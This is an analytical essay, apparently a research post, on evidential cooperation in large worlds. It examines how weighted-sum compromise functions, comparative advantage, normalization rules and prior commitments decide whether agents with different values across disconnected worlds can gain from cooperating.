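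The closest economic model is in Dornbusch, Fischer and Samuelson's *Comparative Advantage, Trade, and Payments in a Ricardian Model with a Continuum of Goods* (1977). It has two countries, home and foreign, and a long list of goods, ordered by how productive home's workers are relative to foreign ones. If wages at home are 1.5 times as high as abroad, home produces the goods in which its workers are more than 1.5 times as productive, and the foreign country produces the rest. The goods correspond to our worlds and the two countries to our two values. The wage ratio sets the cut-off, as the weight ratio does in the shared sum, but it works in the opposite direction, since a higher relative wage at home shortens home's part of the list, while a higher weight for A lengthens A's part.

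The wage ratio must also let each country's earnings pay for its purchases. Suppose the two countries have the same number of workers and consumers everywhere spend fixed shares of their income on each good. If home makes the goods that attract 60 per cent of all spending, its workers earn 60 per cent of all income, so their wage must be 1.5 times the foreign wage. If it were higher, home would lose some goods to foreign producers and its earnings would no longer support the higher wage. Only one wage ratio satisfies both the cut-off and the balance of payments. The shared sum has the cut-off but no balance-of-payments condition, so the parties must choose the weights some other way.

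The difference can be large. Suppose there are ten copies of World 1 from the swap example, all inhabited by A's holders, and only one World 2. By default, the ten worlds produce 10 units of A and World 2 produces 1 unit of B. With equal weights, the ten worlds produce 30 units of B and World 2 produces 3 units of A, so A's holders end up with 3 units of A instead of 10.

In a market, the ten populations would compete to supply B to the inhabitants of a single world, World 2. Each could make either one unit of A or three units of B with the same resources, so competition would drive the price of three units of B down to one unit of A. The people of World 2 would make 3 units of A and trade them for 9 units of B. Three of the ten worlds would switch to making B, for totals of (10, 9). Both outcomes are on the frontier, and World 2 makes A in both, as expected from comparative advantage. But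 in the market the ten populations lose nothing, and the whole gain goes to World 2, the scarcer side.

Stein-Perlman makes a related point about goods that take almost no resources to produce. In the example, Alice, who lives elsewhere, places a high value on having a particular QR code somewhere in our universe. A cooperator here could not expect an enormous favour for making it, because others in our universe could make the same code and would accept a smaller favour. Competition would shrink the favour until it only just compensated for the resources used, leaving Alice with almost the entire surplus.

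This argument assumes that several parties in our universe are willing to trade. If one party controlled our whole universe, nobody could undercut her, and she and Alice would have to bargain over the surplus. When everyone maximizes a shared sum, the code has no price. People make it if its weighted value exceeds what the same resources would otherwise add to the sum, and they earn no credit for making it.

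Wants like Alice's are not linear, because a second copy of the code would be useless to her. Stein-Perlman speculates that such wants could still determine how most universes are used. Perhaps a tenth of universes are far better than the rest at producing goods in bulk. The others could then have a comparative advantage in satisfying people who want a small structure in many universes, or a whole small universe used in a particular way.

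### How common the other side must be

So far, the parties have known who lives in each world. Real agents would have to guess, and an agent who suspects that nearly everyone shares her values has little reason to serve other values. In the example with ten copies of World 1, only one world in eleven could serve A in return for A's holders serving B.

Treutlein derives a condition for when cooperation is worthwhile despite this uncertainty, assuming that values are additive across worlds. In a universe with very many agents, what an agent achieves for her own value in her own world is negligible compared with what all the others achieve for it. If she cooperates, her value gains from agents with other values who start to serve it, and loses from agents who share it and, deciding as she does, stop serving it. Cooperation is worthwhile for her if the gain, weighted by how common she thinks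 the first group is, is at least as large as the loss, weighted by how common she thinks the second group is.

With two linear values the condition becomes very simple. Let q be the share of other agents who she believes hold the other value, and suppose that every agent controls one unit of resources. A unit yields o for her value in worlds like her own and x in worlds where people hold the other value. If everyone switches from her own value to the other one, our agent gains qx and loses (1 − q)o. Full exchange therefore pays only if

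x/o ≥ (1 − q)/q.

In a symmetrical case such as the swap example, x/o also equals a world's yield for the other value divided by its yield for its inhabitants' own value.

| Believed share q of agents with the other value | Lowest x/o at which full exchange pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 9 |

The swap example has a ratio of 3, so full exchange breaks even at q = 1/4. In Oesterheld's example, people can do a hundred times as much for others' values as for their own, so a share of about 1 per cent is enough to break even.

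Cooperation can still be possible when q is low. If everyone agrees that one side is much more common, the sides can exchange unequal amounts of resources. With ten copies of World 1, A's holders would need a ratio of about 10 for full exchange, and their ratio is only 3. But they break even if three of the ten worlds switch, and gain if only two do.

The situation is worse if people on each side believe that their own kind is more common. Treutlein considers this more plausible than the reverse and describes differing beliefs as a tax on trade. Suppose both sides in the swap example put q at 0.1. Each expects nine agents to stop serving its value for every one who starts, and that one is only three times as productive. A smaller contribution from A's holders would make the exchange more attractive to them but even less attractive to B's holders, who already expect to lose from it. No proportions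 suit both sides, so they do not trade. In this symmetrical case, all the gains disappear once q falls below a quarter, whereas under diminishing returns they can shrink more gradually.

The same reasoning covers doubts about whether other agents would cooperate. Treutlein suggests including these doubts in the probabilities, so that an agent who will not reciprocate counts the same as one who does not exist. DiGiovanni's objection then raises the threshold. Suppose an agent's choice is three times as strong a sign of what people who share her values will do as of what others will do. The required ratio then triples, and even if the two values are equally common, cooperation in the swap example produces no net gain.

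### Trade in a circle

Treutlein's condition allows an agent's helpers to be different people from those she helps, and with three values this may be necessary. Suppose that, in the earlier three-world example of exchanges around a circle, the holders of A, B and C live in Worlds 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Each world then yields 1 for its inhabitants' own value, 2 for the next value in the circle (B in World 1, C in World 2 and A in World 3) and 0.25 for the remaining one.

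By default, each value receives 1. If A's holders serve B, B's holders serve C and C's holders serve A, each value receives 2, even though no group is helped by the group it serves.

As we saw earlier, no exchange between just two of the values could have produced a gain. In ordinary economies, money solves this problem, since a baker can buy shoes from a cobbler who never eats bread. Stein-Perlman imagines something similar between universes. We would produce diamonds to earn credit with people who love diamonds, and spend it wherever it does most for our own values.

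Worlds that cannot communicate cannot keep a shared record of such credit, although civilizations that simulated one another might be able to work out what it would contain. They don't need the record if they all maximize the same sum. With equal weights, people in each world only have to choose the value with the highest local yield, and their combined choices complete the circular exchange.

A's holders may have reason to help B's holders, who will never help them, because the decision that matters to A's holders is made in World 3. They can think of their own choice as one between serving their own value and serving whichever value they can promote most effectively. C's holders in World 3 face the same choice, except that the value they can promote most effectively is A. If the two groups reason alike, A's holders should expect help from World 3 if they help B, and none if they keep their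 resources for A.

Strict reciprocity would prevent these gains. Stein-Perlman suggests using simulations to cooperate only with those who cooperate. If that meant helping only those who help us, each of the three parties would refuse the one it could help most, and all would remain at 1. Instead, each party has to help anyone who follows the same policy towards others.

Even then, a single defection can hurt someone who has no direct way to respond. If C's holders used World 3's resources for C while the other two parties cooperated, C would receive 3, B would still receive 2 and A would receive nothing. A's holders were never helping C, so they couldn't respond by withdrawing help from it. They could only stop helping B, which would hurt C only if B's holders then stopped helping C.

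## What a small change in the weights does

The parties must settle the weights before they can gain from a shared sum, and they cannot expect to get them exactly right. It therefore matters how much a small change in the weights would alter the outcome.

In a version of the earlier complaint about utilitarianism, someone has to divide $100 between Alice and Bob, who each get one unit of utility per dollar. If Alice's weight is 1.01 and Bob's is 1, the weighted sum is highest when Alice gets all the money. If we swap the weights, Bob gets all of it. If the weights are equal, every division has the same weighted sum, so no choice of weights gives $50 each a higher sum than both extremes.

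Lotteries don't help, because a weighted sum never ranks a coin toss between two outcomes above both of them. If the prize is a hat that can't be divided, the sum may be higher when Alice gets it, higher when Bob gets it, or equal for all lotteries between them.

The same jump occurs if the weights stay fixed but the trade-off changes. With equal weights, a fee of 1 per cent on payments to Bob is enough to send the whole $100 to Alice. One critic of weighted sums calls this behaviour "thrashing".

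The word suggests someone who keeps switching back and forth. The worlds in Treutlein's model would not do that, because he models cooperation between worlds as a one-off decision that agents can commit to. But a tiny difference in the weights the agents commit to could still decide who gets everything.

### Steps and jumps

The $100 is like a single world with a critical ratio of 1. With several worlds and two values, as the weight ratio λ_A/λ_B rises from zero, every world serves B at first and switches to A when the ratio passes that world's critical ratio. A's total therefore stays constant between critical ratios. At each critical ratio, it jumps by everything the switching world can produce for A, while B loses everything that world was producing for B.

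A change in the weights, however large, has no effect unless it moves the weight ratio past a critical ratio, in which case even a tiny change has a large effect. An allocation's stability therefore depends on how far the weight ratio is from the nearest critical ratio on either side. In the two-world example, where the critical ratios are 0.8 and 4, a weight ratio of 2 could double or fall by 60 per cent before either world switched. At 0.81, a fall of little more than 1 per cent would move World 1 from A to B.

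In the swap example, the critical ratios are 1/3 and 3, and every weight ratio between them leads to (3, 3). People who start from equal weights could almost triple A's weight, or cut it to just over a third of its size, without changing what anyone produces. If we scale the weights to add up to 1, A's weight can be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. In the $100 split, by contrast, every weight for Alice except 0.5 gives one person everything.

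This difference corresponds to the shape of the frontier. A corner is the best outcome for a range of weight ratios, while all the points on a flat face are best for the same single ratio. Treutlein notes that on a smoothly curved stretch, the weights for each point are unique.

Trade economists draw the same picture for countries. Glick and Lozada, in a working paper on free trade, construct the joint frontier of Japan and Spain, each of which can turn one good into another at a constant rate. The frontier has a kink where Japan makes 8 units of the first good and Spain makes 4 units of the second. It has the slope of Japan's frontier on one side of the kink and the slope of Spain's on the other. Any relative price between these two slopes leads to the same output, so a small price change within that range doesn't alter either country's production.

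Agreements on a point in the middle of a flat face are the most fragile. Suppose the parties in the two-world example settle on (5, 8), which requires a weight ratio of exactly 0.8. If the people of World 1 use 0.801 instead, the total is (10, 4), and if they use 0.799, the total is (0, 12). In the $100 split, every compromise lies on a flat face, so the example makes weighted sums look especially unsuitable.

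With three values, a change in one value's weight can reduce the total for a second value without affecting the third. In the earlier example of exchange around a circle, equal weights led each world to serve the next value, for totals of (2, 2, 2). This allocation remains best as long as A's weight is less than twice B's, B's is less than twice C's, and C's is less than twice A's. If A's weight rises from 1 to just over 2 while the others stay at 1, World 1 switches from B to A, and the totals become (3, 0, 2). B's total falls to zero while C's stays the same, even though A's weight rose by the same amount relative to both.

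### What a jump costs

In the two-world example, if the right weights are 0.81 for A and 1 for B, the best outcome is (10, 4), which scores 8.1 + 4 = 12.1. If people mistakenly use 0.79 for A, they choose (0, 12) instead, which scores 12 by the right weights. The mistake lowers the score by 0.1, less than 1 per cent, but A's total falls from 10 to 0 and B's triples.

The loss in the weighted sum is small whenever the error in the weights is small. Let λ_A and λ_B be the right weights, and let U_A and U_B be the totals that maximize the sum with these weights. People use the weights μ_A and μ_B by mistake and end up with totals of U′_A and U′_B. By the right weights, their loss is

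λ_A(U_A − U′_A) + λ_B(U_B − U′_B).

With the mistaken weights, the outcome they chose scores at least as high as the one they passed up. Hence

μ_A(U_A − U′_A) + μ_B(U_B − U′_B) ≤ 0.

Subtracting a quantity that is zero or negative cannot make the loss smaller, so

loss ≤ (λ_A − μ_A)(U_A − U′_A) + (λ_B − μ_B)(U_B − U′_B).

The loss is at most the error in each weight times the difference in that value's total, added up over the values. This bound holds for any number of worlds and values. In the example, the error in A's weight is 0.02 and A's total differs by 10, so the bound is 0.2. The actual loss is half of this, 0.1, because the critical ratio of 0.80 lies halfway between the two weights. People would have chosen correctly if A's weight had been 0.80 or more, so only the 0.01 between 0.80 and 0.81 contributes to the loss.

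If no total can be negative and each weight is off by at most 5 per cent, the outcome people choose achieves at least 0.95/1.05, or about 90 per cent, of the highest possible sum. The worst case occurs when A's weight is 5 per cent too high, B's is 5 per cent too low, and every world is almost exactly at the point where these errors switch its allocation from B to A.

The highest achievable sum is a continuous function of the weights, even though the totals jump. In the two-world example with B's weight fixed at 1, the highest sum is 12 when A's weight λ_A is below 0.8, 10λ_A + 4 when it is between 0.8 and 4, and 11λ_A when it is above 4. The slopes of these three lines are 0, 10 and 11, which are A's totals in the three ranges. At the weights where A's total jumps, only the slope of the highest sum changes.

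How reassuring this is depends on where the weights come from. Someone who thinks a unit of A really is worth 0.81 units of B, and who cares about the sum for its own sake, can accept small errors. But the parties here adopt the sum to promote their own values. A's holders get nothing at (0, 12), and they aren't compensated by the fact that B's holders have gained almost as much by some common measure.

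If the weights are only a device for choosing a point on the frontier, it is also unclear what the loss of 0.1 measures. Both (10, 4) and (0, 12) are Pareto optimal, so moving between them wastes nothing. The only effect is that one side gains and the other loses, and these amounts do not shrink as the error in the weights gets smaller.

The expected outcome is less extreme when no one yet knows which side of a critical ratio the weights will fall on. Suppose the parties expect to settle on a weight ratio between 0.7 and 0.9, with every ratio in that range equally likely. Each value then has an even chance of the better outcome, and the expected totals are (5, 8), the compromise that exact weights could not produce. Parties who care only about expected totals, as holders of linear values should, may find this acceptable. However, it requires people in all the worlds to end up with the same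 weights, and the expected division depends on whatever made those ratios likely.

### Many different worlds

In the examples so far, a single world provides most of what one of the values receives. When there are many worlds with different critical ratios, a small change in the weights changes the allocation only in the few worlds whose critical ratios are close to the current ratio of the weights.

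To see how much variety this takes, suppose there are very many worlds with equal resources, and the logarithms of their critical ratios follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Critical ratios at least twice the median are then as common as those at most half the median. The weight ratio starts at the median critical ratio, so half the worlds serve A and half serve B. It then rises by 5 per cent, which adds ln 1.05 ≈ 0.049 to its logarithm. Worlds whose critical ratios lie between the old and new weight ratios switch from B to A.

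| Standard deviation of the log critical ratio | Range that contains about two-thirds of worlds, relative to the median | Worlds that switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 to 2.7 | 1.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 9.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 33.5% |
| 0 (identical worlds) | all the same | all or none |

If the change is small compared with the standard deviation, the share of worlds that switch is about 0.4 times the percentage change divided by the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 1, a 5 per cent change switches about 2 per cent of worlds. The share can't exceed half in this set-up unless the worlds are identical, because worlds with critical ratios below the median already serve A. If the worlds are identical, a small increase in the weight ratio that takes it past their common critical ratio switches them all from B to A.

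The effect on the totals also depends on how productive the switching worlds are. Suppose each world's two productivities multiply to 1, so a world unusually good for one value is unusually bad for the other. With a standard deviation of 1, the 5 per cent change raises A's total by about 2.5 per cent and lowers B's by about the same. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it raises A's total by 65 per cent and lowers B's by two-thirds.

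In both cases, every world still spends all its resources on a single value, so specialization doesn't require the totals to be unstable. Each world switches abruptly from one value to another, but different worlds switch at different weights. With enough worlds, the corners of the frontier are so close together that it looks like a smooth curve.

When few worlds serve a value, a small change in the weights against it switches a larger share of them. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 and the weight ratio favours A so strongly that only the 2.3 per cent of worlds with the highest critical ratios serve B. A further 5 per cent rise in the weight ratio switches 0.25 per cent of all worlds from B to A, which is 11 per cent of the worlds that were serving B.

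Having many worlds does not guarantee that totals change smoothly. If a million worlds fall into two groups, each with its own critical ratio, A's total still moves in two large steps. It also moves in a large step if one world controls most of the resources. This matters because a universe large enough to make cooperation worthwhile may contain many civilizations very much like ours. If worlds with different laws of physics also take part, critical ratios might easily vary by factors of ten or more, and a 5 per cent change would then switch fewer than 1 per cent of the worlds. But if cooperation is feasible only among closely similar civilizations, their productivities may well be similar too, and the standard deviation could be far below 1.

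Mistakes about local conditions can also smooth the response to a change in the weights. People decide by comparing weight times productivity, so overestimating A's productivity by 5 per cent has the same effect on their choice as overestimating its weight by 5 per cent. But an error in the shared weights pushes all the worlds in the same direction, while errors about productivity may differ from world to world. If the inhabitants of identical worlds estimate their critical ratio independently, with a typical error of 5 per cent, the worlds switch gradually as the weights change, just as they would if their true critical ratios had a standard deviation of 0.05. However, people in near-copies of the same civilization would probably use similar methods and make similar errors, so we can't count on the errors to cancel out.

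### When people use different weights

So far we have assumed that everyone uses the same weights, even if those weights are wrong. But people who cannot communicate may arrive at different weights. This can cause waste, because their combined outcome may no longer be on the frontier.

Differences between the weights used in different worlds seem hard to avoid. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR is an older name for evidential cooperation in large worlds) describes an ideal in which all participants follow a single compromise utility function that reflects how common each value is among them. The article adds that asymmetries between participants make cooperation messy but do not defeat it. To calculate the ideal weights, people in each world would have to estimate the values of civilizations they will never observe, and they would be unlikely to all get the same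 answer.

Treutlein proved that shared positive weights always lead to an outcome on the frontier, and that different weights never do if each world's possible outcomes have a smooth boundary. His proof helps show how much the weights can differ when values are linear before the outcome leaves the frontier.

If people in every world use the same weights and maximize their own world's contribution to the weighted sum, together they maximize the whole sum. No one can then increase one value without reducing another, because that would raise a sum that is already at its maximum.

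When boundaries are smooth and people in different worlds use different weights, the combined outcome is not on the frontier. Suppose it were. It would then maximize the sum for some common set of weights. Each world's contribution would also have to maximize the sum for those weights, because otherwise replacing it with a better one would raise the total. But each point on a smooth boundary is the best choice for only one set of weights, up to scale, so people in every world must have used the common weights.

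The last step fails at a kink, where many different weights make the same point the best choice, so slightly different weights can be harmless there. For two linear values, we can say exactly how much the weights may differ. The combined outcome is on the frontier if some common weight ratio would have led every world to the choice it made. This holds when no world serving A has a higher critical ratio than any world serving B.

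In the two-world example, World 1 serves A at any weight ratio above 0.8, and World 2 serves B at any ratio below 4. If people in World 1 use a ratio of 0.9 and people in World 2 use 1.2, they produce (10, 4), the same total as with a common ratio of 1. If people in World 1 use 0.7 and people in World 2 use 5, World 1 serves B and World 2 serves A, and they produce (1, 8), the inefficient outcome described earlier.

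Whether disagreement causes waste depends on its direction as well as its size. If the two worlds exchanged those weight ratios, so that World 1 used 5 and World 2 used 0.7, they would again produce (10, 4), despite ratios that differ by a factor of about seven. Waste occurs only if people in World 1, which has the comparative advantage in A, weight A so much less than people in World 2 do that both worlds serve the wrong value. This requires their ratios to differ by a factor of more than 5, the ratio between the two critical ratios.

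A bias towards one's own value pushes in the harmful direction exactly when there is something to gain from cooperation. In the swap example, A's holders live in the world that is comparatively better at producing B. If they favour A and B's holders favour B, the bias pushes each side towards the default outcome of (1, 1). But small biases do no damage, because each side can weight its own value at up to three times the other's before it stops cooperating.

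With so few worlds and such large differences between them, Oesterheld's demand for a single, impartial set of weights is stricter than necessary. The demand matters more when the worlds are nearly alike. In the earlier example, where the choice was between 10 units for one's own value and 10.5 for the other's, a bias of 10 per cent was enough to prevent cooperation because the critical ratios, 1/1.05 and 1.05, are so close together.

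With many varied worlds, the result lies between these extremes. Take again the normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and productivities that multiply to 1. Suppose that A's holders live in half of the worlds and B's holders in the other half, independently of the critical ratios. If everyone uses equal weights, each value receives 38 per cent more than by default. Both groups of worlds contain a continuous range of critical ratios, so the set of outcomes each group can produce has a smooth boundary, and any difference between the two groups' weights is therefore wasteful.

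The theorem does not determine how much is wasted. If each side multiplies the weight of its own value by 1.1, they lose only about 0.4 per cent of the gains from cooperation, but if each multiplies it by 2, they lose about a fifth. For small biases, the waste grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the bias, because a slightly larger bias affects more worlds, and the wrong choice wastes more in those additional worlds. People with varied worlds can therefore disagree modestly about the weights with little waste, but large disagreements waste much more.

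If A's holders double the weight of their own value while B's holders keep to equal weights, A's total rises by 14 per cent and B's falls by 19 per cent. If both sides double the weight of their own value, both totals fall by about 5 per cent. A's holders cooperate in the first place because they expect others to reason as they do, so they should expect the second outcome.

If all worlds have the same critical ratio, the frontier is a straight line and every combination of choices produces a point on it, so disagreement about the weights wastes nothing. But a small change in a shared weight ratio can move everything from one value to the other. More variety in the critical ratios protects each side's share against errors in the common weights, but it also increases what people can lose by disagreeing strongly about the weights.

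## When some party would refuse the corner

Suppose that in the two-world example, B's holders live in World 1, where a unit of resources yields 10 for A or 8 for B, and A's holders live in World 2, where it yields 1 for A or 4 for B. If everyone serves her own value, the totals are (1, 8). This default is well short of the frontier, so both sides could gain from cooperation, but none of the three corners is better than the default for both.

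| Corner | Weight ratio λ_A/λ_B | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 0) | above 4 | +10 | −8 |
| (10, 4) | between 0.8 and 4 | +9 | −4 |
| (0, 12) | below 0.8 | −1 | +4 |

At (10, 4), each population devotes its whole world to the other's value, as in the swap example. But B's holders give up 8 units of B and get only 4 back. They would do better to refuse, even if they expect A's holders to refuse as well. Treutlein requires any compromise to benefit every party according to that party's own beliefs, because rational agents will otherwise not take part.

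Both sides can gain if B's holders contribute only part of their world. If World 2 serves B and the people of World 1 spend a share s of their resources on A and the rest on B, the totals are (10s, 12 − 8s). A's holders gain if s is above 0.1, and B's holders gain if it is below 0.5. At a share of 0.3, the totals are (3, 9.6), so A's holders gain 2 and B's holders gain 1.6.

All these outcomes lie on the flat face between (10, 4) and (0, 12), where every point has the same weighted sum at a weight ratio of 0.8. The parties can therefore use weights to select this face, but not a point on it. Each end of the face leaves one side worse off than before. At any other weight ratio, maximizing the sum rules out every outcome both sides would accept.

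### Worlds of unequal size

Full exchange fails here because World 2 has too little to offer. If it had r units of resources instead of one, the default would be (r, 8), and full exchange would lead to (10, 4r). B's holders would gain if r were above 2, and A's holders would gain if it were below 10. With three units, for instance, the default is (3, 8) and the corner is (10, 12), which is better for everyone. If r is below 2, the people of World 1 should divide their resources. If r is above 10, World 1 has too little to offer, and the people of World 2 should divide theirs.

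Full exchange suits both sides if r lies between b₁/b₂ and a₁/a₂. Dividing the upper limit by the lower one always gives World 2's critical ratio divided by World 1's. Here that is 4/0.8, so the upper limit is five times the lower one.

In the swap example the factor is nine, so either world could be up to three times as large as the other. But in the earlier case, where each side could produce 10 for its own value or 10.5 for the other's, the party with the larger world would refuse full exchange once its world was more than 5 per cent larger. Gains from trade remain when worlds differ in size, but the parties are less likely to be able to obtain them by devoting each world to a single value, especially when comparative advantages are slight.

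### Whether any weights suit everyone

The critic who complained of "thrashing" also claims that when trade-offs are linear, no weights are acceptable to all the parties. This is true of a single divisible resource, such as the $100 for Alice and Bob. If each would get $10 without an agreement, unequal weights leave one of them worse off, and equal weights don't determine how to split the money.

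The claim also holds in the two-world example with the present inhabitants, but it fails in the swap example, where trade-offs within each world are just as linear. There, any weight ratio between 1/3 and 3 leads to (3, 3), which both sides prefer to their default of (1, 1). No acceptable weights exist when the frontier is straight throughout the region where both sides gain. Linear values make each world's frontier straight, but the combined frontier can still have a corner in that region.

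Oesterheld noticed the same difficulty in his cake example. If the players already know who owns which cakes, he says, no weights reliably produce gains for everyone. The example has two flavours and three players, and for most weights each flavour goes entirely to one player, so at least one player ends up with no cake, although all three started with some.

Ties are the only exception. With weights of 2, 1 and 4 for the three players, a vanilla cake adds 4 to the sum whether player 1 or player 3 eats it, and a strawberry cake adds 4 whether player 2 or player 3 eats it. The division that gives the players utilities of 6, 4 and 2 then has the highest possible sum, 24, but so does giving all six cakes to player 3. Likewise, when there are more values than kinds of world, at least one value gets nothing unless there is a tie.

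Oesterheld suspected that the main condition for finding suitable weights is that expected utilities change continuously as the weights change. Variety among the worlds brings us closer to meeting it. We can replace World 1 with ten small worlds, all home to B's holders. Each can produce 1 unit of A, or an amount of B that rises in equal steps from 0.71 in the first world to 0.89 in the tenth. Together they can still produce 10 units of A or 8 of B, so the default remains (1, 8).

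The frontier now has several corners that both sides would accept. If the three worlds with the lowest critical ratios serve A, and the other seven and World 2 serve B, the totals are (3, 9.81). Any weight ratio between 0.75 and 0.77 leads to this outcome, and any ratio between 0.73 and 0.81 leaves both sides better off than the default. This range is narrow, so parties who choose their weights on other grounds are unlikely to pick a ratio within it.

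### Choosing weights by rescaling

We could try to set the weights by a formula instead of by bargaining, rescaling every utility function to a common standard before adding them up. For instance, we could divide each value's total by the highest total it could reach, by its default total, or by its standard deviation across allocations. The weight ratio λ_A/λ_B is then B's divisor divided by A's.

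| Scale | A | B | Weight ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible total | 11 | 12 | 1.09 | (10, 4) |
| Standard deviation over the four ways for both worlds to specialize | 5.02 | 4.47 | 0.89 | (10, 4) |
| Default total | 1 | 8 | 8 | (11, 0) |

B's holders would refuse all three results. Dividing by the default total is the worst method for them. A's default is so small that each unit of A counts as much as eight units of B, and the side with the least to contribute receives everything.

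Other formulas will not help, because each gives a single number, and any number except 0.8 rules out every acceptable outcome. We could get 0.8 by dividing each value's total by what World 1 alone can produce, which is 10 for A and 8 for B. But this brings back the tie, so the parties still have to decide how much of World 1 goes to A.

In the two-world example, no total can fall below 0, so dividing by the highest total is the same as range normalization, which sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Oesterheld rejects this method for compromises because some agents would have no reason to accept it. For example, a millionaire who gave a beggar's preferences equal weight would dedicate half of her resources to him and get little in return.

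Equal wealth is also not enough to make the method fair. Oesterheld imagines one agent who cares mostly about a state of affairs that people can rarely bring about, and another who sorts outcomes into good and bad. Most decisions can move the second agent's utility a long way towards 1 but can barely affect the first agent's, so the second agent gets her way nearly every time.

He was more hopeful about variance normalization, which scales utility functions so that they all have the same variance. Treutlein reports that MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) support it with a voting model in which people submit utility functions, which are then added together. Under fairly strong assumptions of ignorance, normalizing the variance gives everyone equal voting power, meaning that each person is equally likely to change which option comes out best.

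This property is attractive for a group that must make a joint decision, such as a committee. But equal power over a decision is different from an equal share of the gains, and the parties here don't start with a joint decision. B's holders control the world that is more productive for both values, so they would give up most of what they have if they gave A's holders an equal say over it.

Treutlein objects that the method can leave an agent worse off than without a compromise. In his example, player 1 can give up 1 unit of utility to provide 3 for player 2. Player 2 has two options, one of which is better for both players. By default, player 1 keeps her unit, player 2 takes the better option, and the utilities are (0, 0). The two utility functions have the same variance over the four possible outcomes, so normalization gives them equal weights. The sum is highest when player 1 gives up her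 unit, which leads to (−1, 3).

The example is a weaker objection to variance normalization than it looks. Player 2 already takes the option that player 1 prefers, so he has nothing to offer in return. The default is therefore on the frontier, and no rule could make both players better off. Variance normalization could be defended here as a method for dividing gains, since these players have none to divide. That defense does not cover the two-world example, where both sides could gain and the method still leaves B's holders with half of their default.

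Another weakness of variance normalization is that the variance depends on which allocations we count and how likely we take them to be. Treutlein assumes that all four outcomes in his example are equally likely. Suppose we do the same in the two-world example, but describe World 1 as ten identical small worlds, each of which independently serves A or B with equal probability. This new description leaves the frontier and the default unchanged. But the ten choices tend to cancel out, so World 1 contributes much less to the variance, and the weight ratio rises from 0.89 to 1.43. Both ratios lead to (10, 4) here, but if some world had a critical ratio between them, its allocation would depend on the description.

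Treutlein suspects that similar problems arise for all methods that do not directly pick a point on the frontier, though he has not investigated this in detail.

### Agreeing before the facts are known

B's holders refuse (10, 4) because they know they live in the more productive world. They might have accepted the same weights before they learned this. Oesterheld gives an example with two agents who will each receive two buttons for a distant cake machine and can press only one. The first button sends some cake to the agent who presses it. The second sends 20 per cent more to the other agent. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite taste. The machine makes only one flavour, and the agents don't yet know which.

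Their positions are symmetrical at this stage, so equal weights seem natural. All the cake will then go to whoever prefers the flavour the machine makes. Suppose the two flavours are equally likely and the first button sends one unit of cake. If the machine makes vanilla, agent 2 gets 2.2 units of cake, for a utility of 4.4, and agent 1 gets nothing. If they had both kept their own cake, agent 2 would have had a utility of 2 and agent 1 a utility of 1. In advance, each agent expects a utility of 2.2 with the agreement and 1.5 without it, so both should accept.

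Once they learn that the machine makes vanilla, agent 1 would like to withdraw. Doubling agent 1's weight would solve this problem, because each agent would then send cake to the other, for utilities of 1.2 and 2.4. Both would be better off than if they had kept their own cake. But if they always adjusted the weights this way, each could expect only 1.8 in advance, instead of 2.2. Oesterheld concludes that they should commit to the original weights before they learn the flavour.

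How much this helps in the two-world example depends on what the parties don't know. Suppose they know what each world can produce but think it equally likely that A's holders live in World 1 or World 2. The default is (10, 4) in the first case and (1, 8) in the second, for an average of (5.5, 6). Every corner still leaves one side below this average.

Now suppose instead that both sides know their positions could be swapped. Half the time, the default is (1, 8) and equal weights lead to (10, 4). The other half, A and B trade places, so the default is (8, 1) and equal weights lead to (4, 10). Each side expects 4.5 by default and 7 from the agreement, so both should accept, although the side in the richer world will always get 4 instead of 8.

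Real parties are somewhere in between. They know their own values and roughly what they can contribute, but very little about other worlds. Oesterheld doubts that new information would change the weights much once people have accounted for a few basic factors, since it would have to be reliable information about the multiverse as a whole. This is plausible for information about distant civilizations. But a party whose own world is unusually rich knows that from the start, and it may be reason enough to refuse. Treutlein's requirement applies here too, because even people deciding behind such a veil of ignorance must expect to gain, given what they believe there.

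### Breaking ties with a second sum

If maximizing one weighted sum leaves a tie, it seems natural to break it by maximizing another. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) study this procedure in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*. In the first round, we find all the outcomes that maximize one weighted sum. In the second, we keep only the ones that do best among these under a new set of weights, and so on. Weights may be zero in the early rounds, but every party must have a positive weight in the last.

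The procedure fills a gap in the usual account of the frontier. Suppose we add a third world that can produce B but not A, and give A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0. The sum is the same whether people in the third world produce B or waste their resources. A second round with positive weights removes the wasteful outcomes. Che and colleagues prove that if the set of possible outcomes is closed and convex, an outcome is Pareto optimal exactly when it survives some finite series of such rounds.

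On our flat face, however, a second round does not help. The first round, with weights of 0.8 and 1, leaves every point from (10, 4) to (0, 12). If the second round's weight ratio is higher than 0.8, only (10, 4) remains, and if it is lower, only (0, 12) does. If it is 0.8 again, the whole face remains. Che and colleagues note that the last round may leave a set of outcomes rather than a single one.

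No series of weights can single out a point such as (3, 9.6). If some weights gave it a higher sum than (5, 8), then moving the same distance again along the face, to (1, 11.2), would raise the sum by the same amount, so (3, 9.6) would not be the best point. In a lemma based on this idea, *Supplement to "'Near' Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima"* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proves that all the points inside a face of any dimension maximize exactly the same sums.

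With linear values and finitely many worlds, every Pareto-optimal outcome maximizes a single sum with positive weights, so later rounds aren't needed to reach it. To choose a point inside a face, the parties need a criterion that is not a weighted sum, such as the product of the two sides' gains, which is highest at a share of 0.3. Or they can adopt a share directly, without using weights.

### Many copies of the same world

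If there is only one World 1, its people need to know only what share of their resources should go to A. If the share is 30 per cent, they can devote that much to A, or they can draw lots and devote everything to A with a probability of 0.3. The lottery always ends at (10, 4) or (0, 12), but both options have expected totals of (3, 9.6), which is what matters to holders of linear values. The people of World 2 serve B either way, so they don't need to know the result of the lottery.

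Now suppose that World 1 is a hundred copies, each with a hundredth of the resources. An overall share of 0.3 could mean that every copy spends 30 per cent on A, or that thirty copies spend everything on A and seventy spend nothing on it. The copies cannot agree on which thirty. If people in every copy assume that enough others will serve A, the outcome is (0, 12), and A's holders get nothing in return for having given up their whole world. If people in every copy decide to serve A, the outcome is (10, 4).

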